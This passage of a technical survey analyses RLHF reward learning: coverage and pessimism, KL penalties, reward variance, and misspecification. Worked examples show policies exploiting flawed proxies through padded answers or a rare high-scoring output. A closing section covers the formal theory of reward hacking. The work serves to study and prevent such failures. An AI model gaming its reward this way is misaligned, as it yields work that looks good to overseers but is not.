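| One unit more of quality only | 1 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The penalty cancels the gain from padding. It also removes nearly half the proxy gain from better answers of the same length, because the data contain few pairs that separate quality from length.

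The pessimistic policy's value falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times f times the square-root term for the best policy. As long as the bound on the weights holds, a policy's pessimistic value can't exceed its true value, so no policy is chosen because its value was overestimated. The best policy's value can be underestimated, but only by a limited amount. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy well, meaning that they vary enough along the directions in which it differs from v. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no other method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

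*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) measures coverage with a coefficient equal to one over the probability that the reference policy gives the best answer, averaged over prompts. If that probability is one in a thousand for every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. With pessimism, the guarantee requires this coefficient to be small for one optimal policy, whereas without pessimism it requires coverage of every policy that some candidate reward would favour. The paper adds that pessimism is harder to implement.

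The guarantee also depends on v. If v is the features of a3 in the four-answer example, the penalty on a4 shrinks as n grows, but the penalties on a1 and a2 do not. The pessimistic policy therefore picks a4 once there is enough data. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common features in the data, here those of a2. The large penalties then fall on a3 and a4, and the policy picks a1 or a2 for any n, even if the labeller correctly preferred a3. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees little when the best answer is poorly covered relative to v. Pessimism protects against doing worse than a baseline, so its usefulness depends on how good the baseline is.

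### Coverage with a KL penalty

The four-answer result is about a greedy policy, but developers usually add a KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues extend the pessimistic guarantee to this case in two ways. The first subtracts the uncertainty of the policy's average features, which gives a tighter bound. If v is the average features of a reference policy, the resulting policy is at least as good as the reference with high probability, even if the data cover little else. The second subtracts the uncertainty of each answer separately. Its bound is looser, but this method amounts to a modified reward, which PPO can use directly.

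Pessimism may be unnecessary if the KL penalty is strong. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees of the same order for a policy that uses the fitted reward without a pessimistic correction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy can't make any answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, so the reference policy's coverage extends to every policy that training could choose. This factor also multiplies the paper's bound on the total loss over repeated rounds of data collection, and it grows very quickly as β falls, so the guarantee is weak when optimisation is strong.

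The two results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues measure loss against the best answer, while Wu and colleagues measure it against the best policy under the penalty. If a reference policy wrote the four answers in the same proportions as they appear in the comparisons, it would almost never write a3 and would never write a4. The best penalised policy would rarely write them either, so an error in the first weight would add little loss by Wu and colleagues' measure.

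Other papers adapt pessimism to more realistic reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) builds a confidence set on Zhu and colleagues' inequality, which it calls a standard tool. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores and derives an adjusted reward from that distribution. The linear assumption is still an obstacle to a full theory. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink with more comparisons.

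### Bias and noise in weak directions

Running to convergence removes the bias that early stopping leaves in weak directions, but it lets in noise. For paired comparisons, the large-sample variance that Zhu and colleagues give is the inverse of n times the Hessian. If p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for every pair, this is

variance along direction i ≈ 4 / (nλ_i).

With 1,000 comparisons and eigenvalues of 1.95 and 0.05, the standard errors are 0.05 and 0.28 respectively. They differ by a factor of about 6, the square root of the condition number.

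The better choice depends on the amount of data. With true weights of (1, 0) and a start from zero, the squared error along the weak direction is 0.5 before training. If training stops when it has learned a share s of the weak component, the expected squared error is about

0.5(1 − s)² + s² × 4/(0.05n).

| Comparisons | Squared error at convergence | Squared error at the best stopping point | Share learned at that point |
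|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.069 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0079 | 98% |

With 100 comparisons, training to convergence gives a worse estimate along this direction than no training at all. Early stopping reduces the error considerably, but it gives length an average weight of 0.31, so the reward tends to favour long answers. At convergence the average weight is zero, with a standard error of 0.64, so the reward may favour long or short answers depending on chance. A policy can exploit either error. Refitting the reward on new comparisons would reveal the noise, because the weights would change, but not the bias if training stopped at the same point.

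Developers can reduce both problems by choosing which pairs to compare. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking labellers about the pairs with the largest √(δᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ δ), which differ most along directions that the data cover poorly. If a developer with 1,000 comparisons adds 50 in which one answer is a unit better and the other is a unit longer, the variance along the weak direction falls about as much as it would with 2,000 more ordinary comparisons. The 50 comparisons also add curvature along that direction, which makes gradient descent faster there.

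### Directions without any data

If no labelled pair varies along some direction, its eigenvalue is zero and the loss is flat along it. The gradient is a combination of the feature differences δ, so gradient descent never changes the weights in that direction. For example, if a developer shows labellers only pairs of equal length, the comparisons can neither create a preference for length nor correct one that the initial weights had. Zero eigenvalues are unavoidable when there are fewer comparisons than features. With 4,096 features and 3,000 comparisons, at least 1,096 directions have no data. A ridge penalty sets the weights along these directions to zero regardless of the labellers' choices.

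Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, a constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt matters only if the developer compares scores across prompts, such as by discarding every training answer below a fixed score. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the general rule that ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result.

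There is more ambiguity when an agent takes several actions in sequence and someone infers its reward from its behaviour, which is the task of inverse reinforcement learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus, of weight β, for keeping its choices random. Even complete knowledge of its policy π and its environment leaves the reward open. For any function V of the state, the reward

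r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − g × (average of V over the next state)

produces exactly the same policy, where g is the discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards. With N states and k actions there are Nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only N(k − 1) independent numbers, so N remain free. When g is zero, only the present action matters and V(s) is simply a shift that depends on the prompt. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to general state and action spaces.

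Comparisons can reveal more about a reward than observed behaviour can. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between short segments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step if the labellers' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The errors make this possible because how often labellers choose one segment over another shows how far apart the two are in value. Labellers who never made errors would reveal only the order of the segments, which isn't enough to choose well when actions have uncertain outcomes. If labellers compare only whole episodes, some ambiguity about the reward remains, but it doesn't change which policy is best in the same environment.

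Behaviour does not fully determine the reward behind it, and this ambiguity can do harm in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Many such rewards give each action the same average value in the training environment, so the agent behaves identically under all of them. Where a new environment changes the probabilities of the next state, these rewards can give an action any average value, so the data guarantee nothing about the agent's behaviour there.

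Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. They add that the recovered reward is stable only if the equations that combine the two sets of observations are well conditioned.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which two environments determine the reward in theory but barely do so in practice. An agent receives a reward for being in one of two states, but its actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in the other. Because its actions matter so little, a reward with the opposite sign fits its behaviour almost as well. An agent trained on this reversed reward mostly leaves the rewarded state in a new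 environment where it can choose whether to stay. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test of identifiability with the angles between the sets of reward changes that each environment leaves undetermined. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses these angles to design environments for its experiments.

### Fitting with reward-weighted samples

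Reward model training normally weights all examples equally, but an optimised policy produces mostly high-scoring answers, so a developer could give high-scoring examples more weight. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses this weighting for a two-layer network trained on numerical scores rather than comparisons. In its setup, an answer's features are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the true reward is a polynomial, bounded above, in a single combination of them.

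While the first layer is trained to find that combination, u, each example has a weight of e^(score/β₁). This weighting can reveal a signal that ordinary correlation misses. For example, the reward −(u⁴ − 6u² + 3) has no correlation with u or u², but after exponential weighting it correlates with u², and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d. The temperature β₁ must not be too low at this stage, or a few misleading high scores would dominate training. The lowest safe value does not depend on d.

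The second layer then fits the reward, weighting each example by e^(score/β₂), where β₂ is the temperature at which the policy will use the reward. Lowering β₂ brings the policy closer to the highest rewards but increases the errors, because a few high-scoring examples then determine most of the fit.

The size of this effect depends on where the weights come from. If they come from people's own scores and the reward has an ordinary rounded peak, halving β₂ multiplies the part of the bound due to the network's limited accuracy by about 3.4. Developers are more likely to take the weights from an earlier proxy reward. If that proxy depends on ten directions, halving β₂ can multiply the same part of the bound by 64. In both cases, poorer coverage adds to the increase. These figures are upper limits, and the proxy in the analysis is a network whose last layer is still random, so a good proxy might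 do much better.

Higuchi and colleagues use the bounds to define the range of β₂ for which the learning error stays within a chosen tolerance. The extra error from an imperfect proxy narrows this range, so a developer who weights examples by a proxy rather than by people's scores may have to optimise the policy less strongly.

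## Theory of the policy: how optimising a learned reward shifts the features

The large errors that comparisons leave along weak directions do harm only if the policy moves along those directions, and a KL penalty discourages such moves. For a linear reward and normally distributed features, the two effects cancel exactly. This result comes from a direct calculation with the formula for the penalised optimum, not from a theorem in the literature, and it depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

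### How far each feature moves

The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(θ̂ᵀφ/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Let t = 1/β be the strength of optimisation. As t rises, the log-probability of an answer changes at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the policy's average proxy reward. The average features therefore change at the rate

d(average features)/dt = Σ_π θ̂,

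where Σ_π is the feature covariance over the current policy's answers to one prompt. At t = 0 this is Σ_ref, the covariance over the reference policy's answers, so to first order

shift in average features = Σ_ref θ̂ / β.

With many prompts, Σ_ref is the average of the covariances within each prompt. If the features are normally distributed, the exponential factor changes their mean but not their covariance, so the formula is exact for every β.

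Optimising a reward can shift a feature that has no weight in it. Suppose quality and length have a correlation of 0.95 in the reference policy's answers, as in the earlier example. Optimising a perfect reward, with weights (1, 0), then makes answers 0.95 units longer for every unit that quality increases. Longer answers after training are therefore not enough to show that the reward is faulty.

### Gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence

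Multiplying the shift by the true weights gives the gain in true reward, θ*ᵀΣ_ref θ̂/β. For normally distributed features, the KL divergence is θ̂ᵀΣ_ref θ̂/(2β²). Let σ* and σ̂ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the reference policy's answers, and ρ the correlation between the two rewards. Eliminating β gives

proxy gain = σ̂ √(2·KL)

true gain = ρσ* √(2·KL).

Quadrupling the divergence doubles both gains. The best possible policy at the same divergence has ρ = 1, so an imperfect proxy loses a fixed share, 1 − ρ, of the available gain. Some penalties that developers have since tested are based on this correlation.

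In this model, the true reward has no turning point. It rises throughout optimisation if ρ is positive and falls throughout if ρ is negative. An error in the weights wastes some of the optimisation but never makes a rising reward start to fall. Over-optimisation must therefore come from something the model leaves out.

The square root holds more generally as an upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that no policy, however it is trained, can change a reward's average by more than √(2σ²·KL) if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. Sub-Gaussian means roughly that the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a related limit for policies that draw several answers and choose among them partly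 at random. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) uses the same inequality to show that the penalised objective can't exceed the reference policy's average reward by more than σ²/(2β).

The inequality also applies to the error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_e, the proxy gain and the true gain differ by at most σ_e√(2·KL), whatever the shape of the feature distribution. This limits how much the proxy gain can overstate the true gain at a given divergence, but the true reward can still fall.

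To explain such a fall, Mroueh also assumes that the proxy overestimates the true reward by an amount at least proportional to the KL divergence. A term proportional to the divergence eventually overtakes one proportional to its square root, so the upper limit on the true gain starts to fall. In the normal model the overestimate grows only with the square root, so the true reward keeps rising. The assumption describes over-optimisation more than it explains it, because it leaves open why the overestimate grows so quickly.

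### Why the condition number cancels

Now suppose that the reference policy also wrote the answers that people compared, with both answers in a pair drawn independently for the same prompt. Then Σ_D = 2Σ_ref, because the variances of independent answers add. Let

ε = √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ_ref (θ̂ − θ*)),

which is the error in the weights measured over the reference policy's answers. It equals the error on the labelled pairs divided by √2. The true gain that a policy forgoes because of reward error is (1 − ρ)σ*√(2·KL), and as long as ρ is not negative,

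loss from reward error ≤ ε √(2·KL).

This follows because ε is at least σ*√(1 − ρ²), which is at least σ*(1 − ρ). Substituting the bound of Zhu and colleagues for the error on the labelled pairs gives a loss of at most

(C/γ) √((d + log(1/α)) / n) × √KL.

The loss depends on the number of features, the number of comparisons and the KL divergence. The eigenvalues of Σ_ref do not appear, so neither does the condition number. (The bound assumes bounded features, so for normal features the substitution is approximate.)

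Along any single direction, the variance of the fitted weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the data, whereas the policy's shift is proportional to that variance, so every direction contributes equally to ε². Put differently, neither a fully converged fit nor a KL penalty depends on the units of the features, and changing the units alone can make an ill-conditioned covariance well-conditioned.

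For a reward model with 4,096 fixed features, 100,000 comparisons and a true reward with a standard deviation of 1, the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.18, ε is about 0.34 and ρ is about 0.95. The policy misses about 5% of the available gain whether the condition number is 10 or 10 million.

For small errors the bound is loose, because the loss is proportional to ε² rather than ε. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) shows that, in general, a policy's shortfall in the penalised objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. If that objective uses the true reward, the shortfall in the normal model is ε²/(2β). Since ε² falls in proportion to 1/n, halving the shortfall takes twice as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many that the bound would imply. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024)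 proves this faster rate outside the normal model, when the target error is small and the reference policy has sufficient coverage.

### The two-feature example with a policy

After 20 steps of gradient descent, the learned reward in the earlier example had weights of (0.70, 0.30), although people cared only about quality. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.996 under the reference policy. The table compares a deliberate change towards padding with the best policies for the learned and true rewards at a divergence of 2 nats.

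| Change to the average answer | Quality | Length | Proxy gain | True gain | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the true reward | +2.00 | +1.90 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Best for the proxy | +1.99 | +1.95 | 1.98 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Padding | −2 | +10 | 1.6 | −2 | 728 |

The policy trained on the flawed reward loses less than half a percent of the gain. Even after a single step, when the weights are (0.51, 0.49), the learned reward has a correlation of 0.988 with the true reward. The other 150 steps of gradient descent add only about 1% of the gain when a KL penalty holds the policy near the reference.

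Padding raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which is the change a developer would worry about. It requires a divergence of 728 nats from the reference policy, because that policy almost never writes answers that are much longer but worse. An optimal policy can raise the proxy by the same amount with a divergence of only about 1.3 nats, by improving quality and length together. Finding the padded answer by sampling from the reference policy would take about e^729 attempts.

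A policy without a penalty maximises the proxy reward alone. Suppose its best honest answer is one unit better and one unit longer, for a proxy gain of 1.0. It will choose the padded answer instead, because that gains 1.6. The weight of 0.30 on length, which did almost no harm before, now determines the outcome.

### What breaks the cancellation

Comparisons often come from another source, such as an older model or a public dataset. Σ_D then no longer equals 2Σ_ref, and the squared error ε² can grow by a factor equal to the largest ratio, in any direction, of the variance in the policy's answers to half the variance in the comparisons. If the developer fits the weights (0.70, 0.30) to answers in which length rises with quality, then trains a policy in whose answers the two vary independently, the correlation ρ falls from 0.996 to 0.92. Under that policy, the weights (0.51, 0.49) have a correlation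 of only 0.72. Xiong and colleagues expect comparisons collected from successive policies during training to cover the best policy much better than a fixed dataset does, because those policies move towards it.

Greedy maximisation removes the limit on the KL divergence, so √(2·KL) no longer limits the loss. This is why a greedy policy fails in the four-answer example of Zhu and colleagues. Even an objective that includes a KL penalty may not limit the divergence in practice. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that Direct Preference Optimization can produce a policy at an infinite divergence from the reference when the comparisons cover only some of the possible answers. The method adjusts probabilities only through the answers in its dataset, whereas reinforcement learning samples the policy's own answers and can penalise drift in them. Direct Preference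 Optimization gave better results on summarisation and general chat when a KL penalty on sampled answers was added.

Song and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on KL divergence alone. At a given KL divergence from the reference policy, a policy can make an answer up to exp(KL/π(y|x)) times as likely, where π(y|x) is the answer's new probability. At 1 nat, an answer with a new probability of 10% could have become 22,000 times as likely. An average error that is small over the reference policy's answers can therefore grow exponentially when the policy changes. The sub-Gaussian assumption limits this growth, but it does not cover heavy-tailed errors on rare outputs.

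The covariance may also change as the policy moves. For any proxy and true reward, linear or not, the true reward of the optimal policy changes with t at a rate equal to the covariance between the two rewards over the current policy's answers. This rule has the same form as the Price equation from evolutionary biology. With normally distributed features, the covariance stays constant. With other distributions, it may become negative, and the true reward begins to fall when the covariance crosses zero.

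Three kinds of answer are enough to produce a turning point. Suppose the reference policy gives plain answers (quality 0, length 0) half the time, thorough answers (quality 1, length 1) 40% of the time and padded answers (quality 0, length 5) 10% of the time. With weights of 0.70 on quality and 0.30 on length, the three kinds of answer have proxy rewards of 0, 1.0 and 1.5, respectively.

| Penalty β | Thorough answers | Padded answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Covariance of the two rewards |
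|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.65 | 55% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 75% | 1.37 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 97% | 1.49 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces plain answers with thorough or padded ones, which both score higher. Once few plain answers remain, raising the proxy reward further means replacing thorough answers with padded ones. The turning point comes at only 0.33 nats. A developer who measured the correlation between the rewards under the reference policy would find a respectable 0.65 and see no sign of the reversal.

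### Which features move first during training

The formulas so far describe the optimum, but developers train a policy with a limited number of gradient steps. In a log-linear policy, π_w is proportional to π_ref·exp(wᵀφ), and the optimum is at w = θ̂/β. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, derive the gradient of the penalised objective for such a policy. After dividing the objective by β, it is

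gradient = Σ_π (θ̂/β − w).

This gradient has the same form as that of a squared-error fit, except that the covariance is over the policy's own answers. Without a KL penalty, the plain gradient is Σ_π θ̂. In both cases, weights along high-variance directions grow first.

The average features respond even more unevenly. A small change in w shifts them by Σ_ref times that change, so the first gradient step moves them in proportion to Σ_ref² θ̂, whereas at the optimum they have moved in proportion to Σ_ref θ̂. In the two-feature example, the features move 39 times as far along the strong direction as along the weak one per unit of reward weight at the optimum, and about 1,500 times as far in the first step. A policy trained briefly therefore has little opportunity to exploit a reward error along a weak direction, but it is just as slow to find a real improvement there, such as a better answer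 of the same length.

So although the condition number cancels at the optimum, it still affects training time. Li and colleagues isolate this stage by giving the policy the true reward. If the policy's features vary in every direction and there are enough training prompts, the gradient is zero only at the true weights. With weaker coverage, the bound on the policy's shortfall still shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts, but its constant grows with the condition number of the policy's feature covariance. Stopping gradient ascent after T steps adds a term proportional to T^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as many steps. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the predicted trends.

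Preconditioning would remove the imbalance here too. The natural policy gradient multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of Σ_π, which makes the first step proportional to θ̂ and the shift in features proportional to Σ_ref θ̂, as at the optimum. For a general network, this method requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which is impractical for a large language model.

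### Reward variance and flat objectives

A log-linear policy also shows why some rewards are slow to optimise. If the policy follows the plain gradient, the proxy reward initially rises at a rate of θ̂ᵀΣ_ref²θ̂. This rate is at most the largest eigenvalue of Σ_ref times σ̂², the variance of the proxy reward over the reference policy's answers. A reward that gives all likely answers nearly the same score has a small variance, so the objective is almost flat.

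*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for language models in general. The time needed to raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold raises this lower bound tenfold. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the initial gradient, which rules out a gradient that starts small but grows quickly once training begins.

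Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent answers, which is the single-score version of Σ_D = 2Σ_ref. It depends on the size of the gaps between scores, whereas accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, depends only on their order. Razin and colleagues use this difference to build a reward that ranks every pair correctly but takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy, because it gives the likely answers nearly equal scores. Another reward ranks almost every pair wrongly yet improves the policy quickly, because it scores one good answer far above all the others. They also prove that which of two rewards works better can depend on the initial policy, since a reward may separate the scores of one policy's likely answers but not another's.

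The main experiment used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of true reward, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against six proxies. Five were reward models that differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the initial policy. The sixth kept the true reward's ranking but compressed the gaps between scores. All were rescaled to a common range before training.

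| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

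Training on the proxy that kept the true ranking but compressed the gaps improved the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward did worse than training on one of the proxies. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general.

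The advantage of high variance was temporary. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and some could reverse. Razin and colleagues also found that accurate rewards usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. The square-root formula predicts this because, at a fixed divergence, the true gain depends on the correlation ρ and not on the proxy's variance, which affects only how quickly training reaches that divergence. A developer may therefore choose a different reward model depending on whether the candidates are compared after a fixed number of steps or at a fixed divergence.

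Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance but is not an easy fix. When the true gradient is small, sampling noise dominates its estimate, and scaling amplifies the gradient and the noise equally. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the trends.

Reward variance also helps to choose training prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a simple policy-gradient method, the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance, and uses this to select prompts for a model that reasons about images. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) also treats variance as a sign that a policy can learn from a prompt. If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, nothing indicates which answer to prefer. But high variance does not show that the reward is correct. In a second experiment by Razin and colleagues, one public reward model had the highest variance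 for every initial policy and produced the largest proxy gains, but it was inaccurate and those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward variance at the start can also mislead, because it may collapse during training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, follow individual answers through policy-gradient training of a log-linear policy without a KL penalty. If the answers have unrelated features of equal size, the score inside the exponential, wᵀφ(y), changes for each answer y at the rate

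π(y) × (proxy reward of y − average proxy reward).

An answer can therefore gain probability because its reward is high or because the policy already gives it often. When the best answer is rare and a mediocre one is common, the mediocre answer gains probability first, and the best answer may lose it. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the variance of the reward is close to zero and training stalls.

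In one of their simulations, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. Training on these rewards stalled at the mediocre answer, and for longer when the best answer started out rarer. Wrongly setting the mediocre answer's reward to −1 sent the policy directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can avoid an arbitrarily long delay. The erroneous reward had a lower initial variance than the true one, so choosing the reward with the higher initial variance would have led to slower training.

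Other errors have little effect. An answer whose mistaken reward is below the policy's average usually loses probability anyway, unless it resembles high-scoring answers. An error on an answer that the initial policy almost never gives also has a negligible effect for a limited training time. Gradient training may therefore stop long before the policy nearly always gives the worthless answer, as the optimal policy does in the earlier one-in-a-million example. This protection is weak over long runs, because the largest initial probability for which the proof holds shrinks exponentially with training time.

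A familiar kind of harmful error gives a bad answer a higher score than the best one. Shang and colleagues also include errors that give bad answers mediocre scores. These errors don't change which answer is best under the proxy, but if such an answer is common, it can slow training just as a truly mediocre answer can.

Whether marking down mediocre answers helps depends on how their features relate to those of the best answer. If the features point in opposing directions, making a mediocre answer more likely makes the best one less likely, and the policy may never reach it. If the features are very similar, making the mediocre answer more likely also helps the best one, so a low score for the mediocre answer may prevent the policy from finding the best one.

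Shang and colleagues used these results to modify the accuracy test for reward models. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average, since such answers are unlikely to gain probability. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared the test scores with the resulting gains in true reward. The modified test usually predicted those gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

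The stalling effect also appeared in an experiment with written rewards, where a model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only when the answer met both. If the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier constraint, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included cases where half points taught both constraints quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the initial probabilities are not enough to decide which reward to use.

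## Theory of misspecification: proxy failures that good conditioning does not prevent

Gradient descent can reach the minimum of its loss in one step and still return the wrong reward. The simplest cause is something that people care about and the reward model cannot represent. Suppose people score answers for accuracy, but the reward model receives only length and clarity. For features with a mean of zero, minimising the average squared error gives the weights

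θ̂ = Σ⁻¹ Cov(φ, r*),

where Σ is the covariance of the two features over the scored answers, and Cov(φ, r*) lists each feature's covariance with the true reward. If length and clarity are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the condition number κ is 1 and one step is enough. If accuracy also has a variance of 1, and its correlations with length and clarity are 0.6 and 0.3, those two numbers are the fitted weights. More scores only make them more precise. Length gets a weight of 0.6 although nobody wanted length.

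An omitted feature doesn't always lead to over-optimisation. The optimal penalised policy reweights the reference policy's answers by their proxy scores, which here depend only on length and clarity. Answers of a given length and clarity therefore keep the same average accuracy. With normally distributed features, the fitted score equals that average, so each point of proxy reward brings a point of true reward. The policy gets 67% of the gain that a perfect reward would bring at the same KL divergence. The omission does harm when the fitted score is wrong for some unusual answers, or when the scored answers came from another model in which length and accuracy were more closely linked.

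*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists three sources of error: stopping early, limited data, and a model that cannot represent the best solution. It treats misspecification separately, because a model free of all three errors would still satisfy only the objective it was given. Better conditioning can reduce the first two errors, but it can't supply a missing feature.

### A rare output that reverses the gain

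*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The proxy score is 60% true value and 40% a spurious score that people happened to reward in their choices.

| Output | Probability under the reference policy | True value | Spurious score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
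| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Gans calculates that the average true value starts at 0.743 and approaches 0.4 as the penalty vanishes. The formula for the optimal policy gives the values in between.

| Penalty β | First output | Second output | Third output | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
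| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

As with the plain, thorough and padded answers earlier, optimisation first removes the lowest-scoring output and then shifts towards the flawed one, whose proxy score here is only 0.02 points higher than that of the best output. The true value peaks at a divergence of about 0.6 nats. Normally distributed features produce no such peak, but here an output with a 2% probability under the reference policy is enough to cause one. The proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.88 under that policy, so the proxy would look good in an ordinary test.

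A developer could try to repair the proxy by fitting true values to it with least squares. With a single feature, the condition number κ is 1 and the fit is immediate, but it multiplies the gaps between scores by 1.95 and still ranks the third output highest. That output accounts for about 95% of the remaining squared error. If the developer also measured the spurious score, least squares on the two features would recover the true values exactly. After rescaling each feature to a variance of 1, the condition number would be 1.7, so the correct reward is slightly worse conditioned than the wrong one.

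Gans generally prefers to leave the language model unchanged and apply preferences afterwards, by sampling several outputs and choosing among them. This keeps the objective easy to change, but it offers little protection if the choice is based on the same faulty score. The highest-scoring of four samples has an average true value of 0.84, while the highest-scoring of 100 averages 0.47, because the 100 samples usually include the third output.

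### Proxies that no optimisation can exploit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise without limit. They call two rewards hackable, for a given set of policies, if some change of policy within the set raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. They prove that if the set includes all small variations around some policy, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

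This is because a policy's average reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Two linear functions increase and decrease under the same changes only if their coefficient vectors point in the same direction. In the earlier example with quality and length, the true reward and the one learned after 20 steps of gradient descent differed on whether padding was an improvement.

Finishing the fit makes such disagreements rarer and more extreme. The proxy and the true reward disagree on 13% of the directions in which the two features could change after 20 steps, and on 0.3% after 151. By then, a policy has to add more than 99 units of length to make up for one lost unit of quality under the proxy. The proxy is still hackable, because the theorem implies that only an exact proxy is unhackable. This holds even if we consider only policies close to the proxy's optimum, or only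 nearly deterministic ones.

Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies do exist for every finite set of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected. The corrected condition is that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only two of the rooms is unhackable, since the omitted room is never worth more than a counted one. If the proxy counts only one room, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning that room above cleaning the other two together. The result for finite sets doesn't cover the training of a language model, whose probabilities vary continuously.

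Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only error is to score down some elaborate behaviour that people would love, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. Training is unlikely to find such behaviour, and a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

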